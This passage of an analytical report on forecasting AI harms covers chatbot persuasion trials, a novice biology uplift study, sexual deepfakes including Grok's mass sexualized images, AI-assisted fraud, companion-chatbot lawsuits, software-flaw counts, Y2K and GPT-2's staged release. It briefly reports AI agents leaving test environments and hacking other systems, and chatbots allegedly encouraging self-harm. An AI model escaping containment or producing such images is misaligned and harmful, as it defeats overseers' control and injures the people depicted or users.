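Whether voters would have these conversations at all is the most important unmeasured factor for a forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. A campaign would have to attract people who were busy, bored by politics or suspicious of the sender. If one in fifty of the voters it invited took part, the average effect across everyone invited would be a fiftieth of the effect in the trial. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* calls the difficulty of engaging people perhaps the most important constraint, since the long, fact-filled conversations that work best may also be the hardest to get people to have.

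Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so reaching voters seems a much smaller problem for the companies that run these chatbots than for a campaign. A company could instruct its chatbot to argue for a candidate in other people's conversations, which a campaign can't do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The main uncertainty about campaign chatbots is whether voters will agree to talk to them. Because general-purpose assistants already have users, a forecast about slanted ones depends instead on whether a company would slant them and whether anyone would notice.

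A campaign's opponents would also respond to its chatbots. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) tested conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions. A short warning that the chatbot was politically biased cut its persuasive effect by 28%. Rival campaigns would have reason to issue such warnings, true or not, and to use their own chatbots. If the two sides' chatbots were equally persuasive, they might change many minds without changing the election result.

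The trials could also understate the effect. Most measured the result of one conversation, while a person may talk to an assistant every day for years. Repeated conversations might keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might tire of them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this open. This is the potato chip objection again, and it has more force with chatbots because many people already use them heavily.

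Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, so a field trial is practical. A campaign could randomly choose which voters to invite to chat, then survey everyone on the list, whether or not they had replied. To measure votes as well as opinions, it could randomize whole precincts. Until such results are available, forecasters have good reason to expect a chatbot to persuade more than an ad does in a single sitting, but very little basis for predicting how many votes it would change.

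### Whether AI helps novices in biology

Forecasts about AI and biological weapons have faced a similar gap between test and use. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of how to plan and correct laboratory procedures. These tests measured the model alone, on questions written by experts. A novice using a model has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand. Many people nevertheless inferred from the test results that a model could make an untrained person capable.

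In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in summer 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and gave the other 76 the internet without AI. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, and the staff who assessed their results did not know who had used AI.

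Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. They overestimated both the effect of AI and the baseline, because the work was much harder for novices than almost anyone had expected.

With only nine successes, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of showing an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The lack of a significant difference is therefore compatible with AI being fairly useful, and other results from the trial suggest that it was. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no single difference was significant, and its members tended to get further before they failed. An analysis that pooled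 all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. On the one task with enough successes to check, the participants who used the models most did not succeed more often.

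Even a precise average could mislead about the risk of a biological attack. A chatbot that moves the average voter by a point gains votes in proportion to the number of people it reaches, but a biological attack might need only one capable group. The average novice's result therefore matters less than how much AI helps the most able and determined people, and a trial of 153 volunteers can provide little evidence about them. On the other hand, the tasks covered only part of what a real attempt would involve, so finishing them would not have shown that someone could carry out an attack.

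The result also dates quickly, because the trial ended in August 2025 and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. Some failures came from wrong answers, which better models should give less often, and from novices' inexperience with AI, which is becoming less common. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Manual skill may improve more slowly, since reading instructions is a poor substitute for practice, but models that can watch a user work and correct mistakes might help there too. A repeat with current models would need more participants, or more time for them to finish, to produce more than the nine successes in this trial.

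## Harms that outgrew the forecasts: sexual deepfakes, fraud and companion chatbots

Most people who made deepfake videos were making pornography, while officials worried about what deepfakes would do to democracy. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl can do harm even if one classmate makes it, shows it to only three others, and all of them know it is fake, whereas a fake made to swing an election has to reach a large audience and change people's minds.

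### What Deeptrace counted in 2019

In October 2019 Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company developing software to detect deepfakes, published *The State of Deepfakes*. The company had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. The four most popular sites for such videos had drawn more than 134 million views, although the oldest dated only from February 2018. Every pornographic deepfake the company found showed a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

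A news report from that week, *The number of deepfake videos online is spiking. Most are porn*, noted that the total had risen 84% since December 2018 and that much of the coverage of deepfakes had been about politics. Henry Ajder, Deeptrace's head of research analysis, also complained that "the debate is all about the politics or fraud" while pornography was already harming many women (Tech Times, 2019).

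The 96% figure may be too high. More than 13,000 of the videos came from nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography, which are easy to search, while Deeptrace would have missed political fakes shared in private chats. But even if it had missed ten non-pornographic deepfakes for each one it found, pornography would still have made up more than two-thirds of the total.

Sexual deepfakes are a missed threat in a loose sense, because the harm grew far out of proportion to the attention it received in public warnings and in the detection research that Raza reviewed. They did not exceed a stated forecast, since Ajder described the present and gave no figure for the future.

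In 2019, one reason to expect few ordinary victims was the work needed to make a sexual deepfake. A service that Tech Times described asked for 250 photos of the person, though some sellers charged as little as $3 a video. Film stars have that many usable photos online, but most schoolgirls do not. That obstacle soon disappeared. The Telegram bot of 2020 was crude, but the apps that Euronews (2026) describes need only one photo from social media and a few seconds.

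### Counting victims

UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million child victims is the most useful figure so far because it counts people instead of files. It covers only 11 countries and excludes adults.

Download figures are harder to interpret. Euronews reports that people had downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times by 2026. This is evidence of demand, but nobody can convert it into a number of victims, because one person may download five apps and make nothing while another uses a single app on a whole class. Some governments lack even basic data. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* points out that Germany has no reliable figures on gender-based violence online.

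### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of real women and children by removing their clothes, adding bikinis or putting them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, had separately estimated the number of sexualized images of women at 1.8 million or more. Grok made them in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

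The Center also drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 9, and judged with the help of AI that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualized. If the same share holds for the full set, Grok made about 3 million sexualized images, or 190 a minute. The Center estimated that 23,000 of these showed children, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports.

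Chance hardly affects the larger number, since a sample of 20,000 gives the share to within one percentage point. The smaller number rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The content of the images creates more doubt than chance does. The 3 million is not a count of victims, because "sexualized" covers much more than nudity, one woman may appear in hundreds of images, and some may show nobody real.

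Grok produced 190 sexualized images a minute. At that rate, it took 80 minutes to match the total number of deepfake videos that Deeptrace found online in 2019. The comparison exaggerates the growth somewhat, because a still picture of someone in a bikini is easier to make and usually less harmful than a pornographic video.

A person with photo-editing software could already have made almost any one of these images by hand, but many more people were willing to do it once it took a single typed sentence. The short formula for expected harm fails here, as it does for the signature machine that brings in 2,000 new forgers. A forecaster who only compared the quality of AI fakes and edited photos would have found a small added effect and missed almost all of the harm.

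Unlike most nudification tools, Grok could also be switched off by a single company. X restricted the feature on January 14, more than two weeks after the surge began, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to generate images that undressed people, according to Engadget. Several countries banned Grok, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

### The European ban

An EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, in a package that also postponed other parts of the AI Act.

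The EU AI Act's ban on "nudifier" apps covers realistic images, video or sound of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in "sexually explicit activities", unless the person has explicitly consented. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes this wording and a separate clause on child sexual abuse material. Companies may still sell an image generator if it has adequate safeguards against such use, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures and “nudifier” app ban*. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's ban on subliminal techniques.

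Regulators should find this ban much easier to apply than the one on subliminal techniques. They only have to show that the system makes such images and that the person shown did not agree, not that anyone changed a decision or suffered a significant loss. However, the wording doesn't seem to cover a fake of a woman in a bikini, which Grok's users asked for, because it shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity.

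When Parliament voted, the EU had also not fully defined how national authorities and the European AI Office would share enforcement, according to one national regulator who spoke to Tech Policy Press. Since the same date, many providers must also mark AI-made content in a way that software can read. Marking helps people who might mistake a fake for a real recording, but it does little for a girl whose classmates share a picture they know is fake.

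The ban is too new for anyone to know whether it works. Repeating a victim survey like UNICEF's inside and outside the EU would help separate the law's effect from that of other changes, such as safeguards that companies add everywhere.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

People were already warning about deepfake fraud in 2019. Ajder named fraud alongside politics as a main subject of the debate that year, and Fortune (2019) reported emerging evidence that scammers were using deepfakes against businesses. These warnings gave no amounts, so it remains an open question how large the harm has become.

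The best official figures come from the FBI, which collects complaints from victims of online crime. In its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26% from the year before. The FBI also labeled AI-related complaints for the first time. There were 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses labeled AI-related | AI share |
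|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All reported crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

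Calls in the cloned voice of a relative in trouble, which feature in many warnings, account for little of this money. The FBI puts losses to such "distress" scams at just over $5 million, less than a thousandth of the total. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but lost 39% of the money.

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. Victims often can't tell that AI wrote the messages they received, so the figures may be too low, as the FBI acknowledges and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports. But someone who put their savings into a fake "AI trading" platform would probably mention AI even if the thieves had used none, and a scam that did use AI might have succeeded without it. The 4.3% therefore doesn't measure AI's added effect or reliably set an upper or lower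 limit on it.

The undercount is probably worst where AI is most useful to scammers. In a typical cryptocurrency investment scam, a scammer befriends the target by text message or on a dating app, leads them to a fake trading site, shows them invented profits, and demands fees when they try to withdraw. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force trafficking victims to do the work. A chatbot could do much of that work and hold thousands of conversations at once. If the chatbot is convincing, the target will report an investment fraud without knowing that AI was involved.

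The growth in total losses doesn't settle whether AI has increased fraud, either. Losses reported to the FBI grew faster before most people had access to a capable chatbot than after. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, then took three years to double again. Even if all the losses in AI-related complaints were new, they would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase from 2024 to 2025.

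The FBI did not use the AI label before 2025, so there will be no official trend until it publishes its total for 2026. Companies that sell fraud detection publish larger estimates. Forecasters should keep these separate from the FBI complaints, because the companies profit from alarm and often extrapolate from their own customers. Deeptrace also stood to profit from alarm in 2019, but its researchers counted videos that others could find too.

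AI-assisted fraud has clearly hurt people, but it is unknown whether the harm has outgrown the forecasts. It would therefore be a mistake to list it beside sexual deepfakes as a threat known to have been underestimated. For a better count, police who seize a scam center's computers could compare how much each worker stole with and without a chatbot, which would directly measure how much the chatbot added.

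### Companion chatbots

Character.AI, which two former Google researchers founded in 2021, lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or people the user invents. In 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the company, alleging that its platform was responsible for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families also sued, some alleging that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm or violence, or had exposed children to sexual content. The company settled five cases early in 2026, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN article in Egypt Independent.

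A settlement ends a case without a court deciding what caused the death. Saved conversations can reveal what a chatbot told a child, which may be damning in itself, but not what the child would have done without the chatbot. Lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of their existing distress.

A companion chatbot could raise its users' risk of suicide without causing a detectable rise in deaths, either among its users or in national statistics. Suppose, for illustration, that an app has a million teenage users and that seven in every 100,000 people of that age die by suicide each year. About 70 users would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect. If the app raised the risk by 10%, there would be seven more deaths, which would be terrible but almost impossible to detect in the total, because the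 number varies by more than that from year to year.

A change in the company's policy might allow a better test. In late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Researchers could compare changes in distress between teenagers who had used the app heavily and similar teenagers who had not. Some heavy users will have moved to other chatbots, and some may have felt worse at first because they lost a companion, so the study would need to run for months.

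In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and sought a buyer. The filing is weak evidence about the alleged harm, because lawsuits can help bankrupt a company whether or not the claims are true. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had contributed to its lack of cash. It was also competing with ChatGPT and Gemini, which have far more money behind them.

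People had worried about attachment to chatbots for decades. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in a program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. His warning was general and gave no number of victims or date, so it can't show whether the later harm was larger than predicted. The lawsuits do not yet establish how many children chatbots have harmed, but they are a good reason to investigate, and for companies to protect children in the meantime.

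### Twice as many software flaws

Even with good records, "larger" can mean several things. Security researchers register newly found software flaws in a public list that gives each one a CVE number. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the list for 2026 has passed 100,000 entries. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 on November 13 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the influx to people searching for flaws with AI.

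Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the listed flaws, and VulnCheck says this share has been stable. That sounds reassuring, but a stable share of a doubled total is a doubled number:

$$0.014 \times 48{,}150 \approx 674 \qquad\qquad 0.014 \times 97{,}664 \approx 1{,}367$$

VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws for 2026 had 1,363 entries by mid-November. Headlines about the share and the number could both be accurate yet leave readers with opposite impressions.

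Some of the increase in the total reflects more registration, because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers. For that reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the total. The number of exploited flaws is a safer measure on its own. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google's count is much smaller than VulnCheck's, presumably because Google applies a stricter test, but both rose.

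Attackers have become faster as well. Cornelißen reports that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study published fixes and work out how to attack computers that have not installed them.

Harm doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of exploited flaws, because one flaw in a widely used mail server can hurt more people than 500 in obscure plug-ins. Publication also gives defenders a chance to fix a flaw that criminals might have found first. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by July 2026 attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI discovered, and that a VulnCheck researcher concluded AI was helping those who look for flaws more than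 those who exploit them. A forecast about harm should therefore predict an outcome such as money lost or days of hospital disruption, and use the number of exploited flaws only as an early sign.

These counts also omit some kinds of incident. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems.

### What the cases have in common

Sexual deepfakes, the clearest missed threat of the group, differ from election deepfakes in four ways. They directly harm an identifiable person, many people want to make them, and their makers don't have to persuade the public of anything. There is also no scheduled date, such as an election, when journalists and researchers watch for the harm. Grok drew the world's attention only because it posted its images publicly, years after private apps had begun making sexual deepfakes.

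Fraud fits three of these features. The victims lose their own money, criminals are eager to commit it, and almost 3,000 people complain to the FBI on an ordinary day. The point about persuasion needs qualifying, because a scammer does have to convince somebody. But a scammer can make a living by convincing five of every 10,000 people contacted, whereas a forgery that changed five votes would not affect the result of most elections.

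The alleged victim of a companion chatbot is also its willing user. Any harm is therefore harder to see, because there is no offender to catch and the user may not complain. The conversations are private and can go on for months, so there is no single event to watch for.

Software flaws fit this pattern less well. Attackers are willing and need no public audience, but the harm often reaches people through a company. The publication of a fix is also somewhat like a scheduled event, after which security researchers watch for attacks. That may be why this harm has much better statistics than the others.

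These features came from looking back at known harms, so they suggest where to look but don't prove that a harm will grow. The subliminal self-help tapes of the 1980s had willing customers, needed no public audience and were not tied to a particular date, but they did little harm beyond their price because the hidden messages had no effect.

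## The year-2000 bug and GPT-2: false alarm or averted harm

Sexual deepfakes spread while officials were worrying about something else. By contrast, governments and companies prepared for the year-2000 bug, spending $200 billion by the lowest common estimate, and very little went wrong when the date arrived. People still disagree about whether the spending prevented a disaster or no disaster was coming.

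In *The last word on Y2K*, the economist Brian Arthur (2000) compared the affair to a medieval town that hires expensive rat preventers after a few sightings in the town hall basement. No plague arrives, and the city fathers ask the preventers to explain the bill. The town would have looked the same whether the preventers had prevented a plague or no more rats had been coming.

### The two-digit year

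Programmers in the 1960s stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 subtracted 65 from 99 and got 34. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. It might then stop, print nonsense or pass the wrong number to another computer.

Some programs failed before 2000. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) tells of a 104-year-old woman in Winona, Minnesota, who was invited in 1992 to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88."

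In July 1998 Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, put the chance of a serious recession at 70%, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998). He thought the American economy could shrink by 5%. The consultancy Gartner expected about 40% of companies worldwide to suffer a "mission-critical" failure, Computerworld New Zealand reported. Gartner's estimates by country included 15% for the United States, 50% for Japan, and at least two-thirds for Russia and China, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*. In September 1999 a US Senate panel added Italy to the countries it worried about, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*.

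Other forecasters were calmer. From September 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices, predicted few, if any, serious disruptions. The White House's Y2K coordinator, John Koskinen, also expected only scattered outages in the United States.

### What the repairs found

Engineers found many of the faults by setting clocks forward. In mid-1998 the operators of a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers to January 1, 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler tried the same thing at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have worked. The faults were real, although Thomas, who collected these cases and had led Deloitte's year-2000 services, had an interest in the repairs looking necessary.

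Frightening examples don't show how common such faults were. Thomas also reports that the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Only about 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those had a problem, which is about three controllers, or 0.4% of the total.

Forecasters were most wrong about embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and elevators. In late 1998 and early 1999, they projected that 2% to 3% would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Koskinen thought the world had 30 to 50 billion such chips, so the forecast fell from roughly a billion failures to half a million at most. Predictions that technological society would grind to a halt had depended heavily on these chips, and testers knew before January 1, 2000 that this part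 of the fear was a false alarm.

Hundreds of faults still appeared after midnight. A video store in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. Medicare paid out $50 million one day late. The Pentagon lost its satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched repair.

The worst case that Thomas describes took much longer to notice. From January 2000, a program used in nine British hospitals got pregnant women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 of them received incorrect Down's syndrome test results. The hospitals learned of the error only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

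### The places that did little

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in newspaper columns before 1 January 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) concludes that most of the money spent on the bug was wasted. His main evidence is that places that did little to prepare had few problems. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and most of Eastern Europe ignored the bug almost entirely, yet neither had a serious breakdown. Nextgov (1999) made the same observation within hours of midnight.

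American officials replied that less advanced countries had fewer computers that could fail. Quiggin calls this explanation absurd for Italy, which had computers everywhere, and adds that countries still running software from the 1970s should have had more trouble than the United States. Most small American firms waited for something to break and then fixed it. Quiggin thinks large organizations should have done the same for all but a few critical systems.

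He also argues that the forecasts could be tested in 1999. Many computers had to handle dates in 2000 well before New Year's Eve, and Gartner expected 35% of all failures to come in 1999, which left about twice as many for later. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the best estimate for 2000 was also zero critical failures.

That estimate is too simple. Even if the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none, so the evidence was compatible with about six in 2000. The year was also quiet while people were busy making repairs. ESJ's *The Y2K Bug Has Already Struck En Masse* (1999) reported that 75% of the largest American companies had already had a date failure. The public had noticed almost none of these failures. This supports Quiggin's view that companies could fix most failures as they came up,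 but it also shows that the bug was widespread.

### How the early starters protected the late ones

Defenders of the repairs answer that countries that did extensive repairs protected those that did few. In 1996 experts estimated that repairs would cost $1 to $2 per line of code and expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. For a company with 500,000 lines, a drop from $1.50 to three cents a line reduced the bill from $750,000 to $15,000.

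Countries that started late also had less to check. In the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen says that engineers concluded after about a year of testing that elevators were safe, so these countries didn't have to check them. Software companies issued patches that worked anywhere, and multinational firms repaired their foreign plants. The Senate committee adds that forecasters may have underestimated how much repair work countries did in the last two months of 1999, and that many countries just set their computers' clocks back.

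Quiggin reasonably answers that if copying was so easy, Australia should have waited and copied too. But this advice works only if someone else goes first, because nobody would have built the cheap tools if every country had waited for them.

Italy also did more to prepare than Quiggin suggests. According to figures that Thomas quotes, it spent about $97 per telephone line on the problem in 1999, half the American figure of $195. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, because American organizations had started earlier. Bulgaria, which spent $2 per line, is better evidence for Quiggin's argument.

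Some of the best evidence comes from businesses that used the same software, only some of which installed the fix. Shops that skipped a free upgrade from the payment company CyberCash charged some customers more than once for the same purchase. The upgrade clearly prevented these repeat charges, but they were a nuisance that shops could correct afterwards.

A large bank, by contrast, had millions of lines of its own code that no outside company could patch. American federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still repairing their systems in mid-1999. Koskinen believed that if everyone had stopped work in early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end," starting with a stock exchange unable to open. He had run the program and so had reason to defend it, but some version of his claim about financial systems is plausible. The hospital error also shows the limit of waiting for failures,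 because a program that gives believable wrong answers may do harm for months before anyone thinks to fix it.

The year-2000 bug was an averted harm in large organizations that depended on their own old software, and mostly a false alarm in elevators, microwave ovens and small shops. Nobody knows how much of the spending went to each group. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, notes that almost no serious research has compared the costs and benefits of the repairs with those of the alternatives.

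### Four tests

The argument over the bug suggests four ways to investigate a harm that did not arrive:

1. Compare places that prepared with places that did not. If both did equally well, the preparation was probably unnecessary, unless one group's work also protected the other.
2. Count the faults people found before the date, along with the number of things they checked and what each fault would have done.
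3. Look at near misses, in which protection failed or came late, and see how much damage followed.
4. Ask whether harm falls as protection rises, among people or places that are otherwise similar.

Ozone depletion is a clear example of an averted harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Two years later, research flights found the least ozone where a form of chlorine was most abundant. Scientists had therefore measured the damage and tied it to its cause before most restrictions on CFCs existed.

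Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases and later banned most of them. Chlorine in the atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and then declined, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. The decline of one banned gas, CFC-11, slowed after 2012 because somebody was producing it again, and scientists traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. Emissions rose when the ban was broken and fell once the authorities enforced it, which is good evidence for the fourth test.

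The first test does not work for ozone because CFCs spread around the whole planet. Scientists cannot compare countries to learn what would have happened without the treaty, so they have to simulate it. A NASA-led team estimated in 2009 that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. Such a simulation deserves more trust than Koskinen's guess about the stock exchange, since it uses chemistry that researchers have checked in the laboratory and the atmosphere.

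### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but published only its smallest version. VentureBeat reported that the company was concerned that the larger versions would write more coherently and that malicious people would use them to automate deepfakes. OpenAI published a medium version in May, a larger one in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the delays gave researchers time to study each version before the next came out. In August OpenAI said that malicious use of the version it had just released could change its plans for the full model.

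By November, people in a survey had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version. Extremism researchers had shown that they could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and two other groups. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far," though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

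GPT-2 allows an unusually direct version of the fourth test because OpenAI removed the protection entirely when it released the full model in November 2019. If the delay had been preventing a surge of propaganda, the surge should have followed. No one has traced such a surge to GPT-2, and free models that were far more capable soon made it obsolete. The protection was also incomplete while it lasted. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes several outsiders who reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019, including one who announced a plan to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

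The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model might have averted some harm by giving defenders nine months to prepare. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone, so the detector can't explain why years passed without a visible disaster.

The fear about GPT-2 itself was very probably a false alarm, though it did little harm. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted," according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, answered that the field needed examples of how to handle risky research and had to create them. That defense is reasonable even if GPT-2 was not dangerous.

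We can learn much less from the outcome about later text generators. Readers rarely know whether a machine wrote a scam email, so a low count of known misuse is weak evidence that misuse was rare. GPT-2's text also became incoherent after a few paragraphs, while today's models can keep up a conversation with a fraud victim for weeks. The company's general concern, that coherent text generators would help people deceive others, may have been right but several years early.

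### The companies' accord of 2024

In June 2023 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that the 2024 elections would be "a mess" because social media was not protecting people from false AI content. In February 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed an accord in Munich, promising to work on preventing, detecting and responding to deceptive AI content about elections. The New Republic's *Stop Overhyping AI Threats to the 2024 Election* (2024) describes critics' complaint that the accord had no clear means of enforcement. Deepfakes did little visible damage in the 2024 elections. Schmidt may have been wrong, or the companies may have fixed the problem he described.

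Several countries voted too early for the accord to help them. Taiwan and Bangladesh held elections in January 2024, and Indonesia voted two days before the signing. Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided any of these elections. The comparison is imperfect because some companies already had their own rules, but it provides no evidence that the accord kept deepfakes from deciding later elections.

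The companies did stop some attempts. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election. That number doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented, just as a count of computer faults doesn't show what each fault would have done. Many of the requests were probably jokes, and anyone ChatGPT refused could try another tool. X had signed the accord too, yet from August 2024 its chatbot Grok made pictures of the candidates with few restrictions.

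The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire came a few weeks before the signing. They show how little the companies could control, since the forger needed only one short recording and a list of phone numbers. Regulators may have done more than the companies to discourage imitators, because the FCC soon banned AI voices in robocalls and fined the consultant behind the calls.

The strongest evidence against giving the accord much credit comes from cheap fakes, such as slowed-down videos and misleading cuts. The accord covered only deceptive content made with AI, so it offered no protection against them. Cheap fakes were far more common than deepfakes in the counts from 2024, and nobody has shown that they changed the result of a national election either. If the accord's protection had been the main thing keeping fakes from swinging elections, cheap fakes should have swung some.

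The accord may still have reduced the number of deepfakes that voters saw, and it could matter more against better forgers than those of 2024. Signatories could help outsiders judge its effect by publishing how many deceptive election fakes they removed in each country, how many people had seen them before removal, and how those figures changed after February 2024.

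## Why some warnings spread and others are ignored

Most deepfakes in 2019 were pornographic, yet the public debate was mostly about politics. The attention a harm gets depends partly on the evidence for it, but also on who gains from the fear and whether anyone has recorded the damage.

### Sellers and their critics

The claims Vicary and Cambridge Analytica made to attract customers became the public's main evidence of danger. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, argued in a 2021 essay that critics help spread such claims by accepting a promoter's account of what a technology can do and changing only the verdict, from wonderful to terrible. He called this "criti-hype." Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, keeps promoting a "mind-control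 ray" to investors. Advertising software that could control minds would be extremely valuable, so an alarmed critic who repeats the claim helps the company.

Vinsel's argument is a good reason to ask where a critic got a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. AI companies have always had an interest in making their models sound powerful, and the models did become powerful. A forecaster should give a company's boasts about its models little weight either way and look for tests run by someone else.

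According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also complained in 2024 that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, and neglect the technologies already hurting people. The research on detecting deepfakes that Raza reviewed fits this complaint.

### The gullible stranger

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described what he called the third-person effect, in which people expect a message to influence others more than themselves. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese planes dropped leaflets on a unit of black American soldiers with white officers, urging the soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had swayed any soldiers, but the army withdrew the unit the next day.

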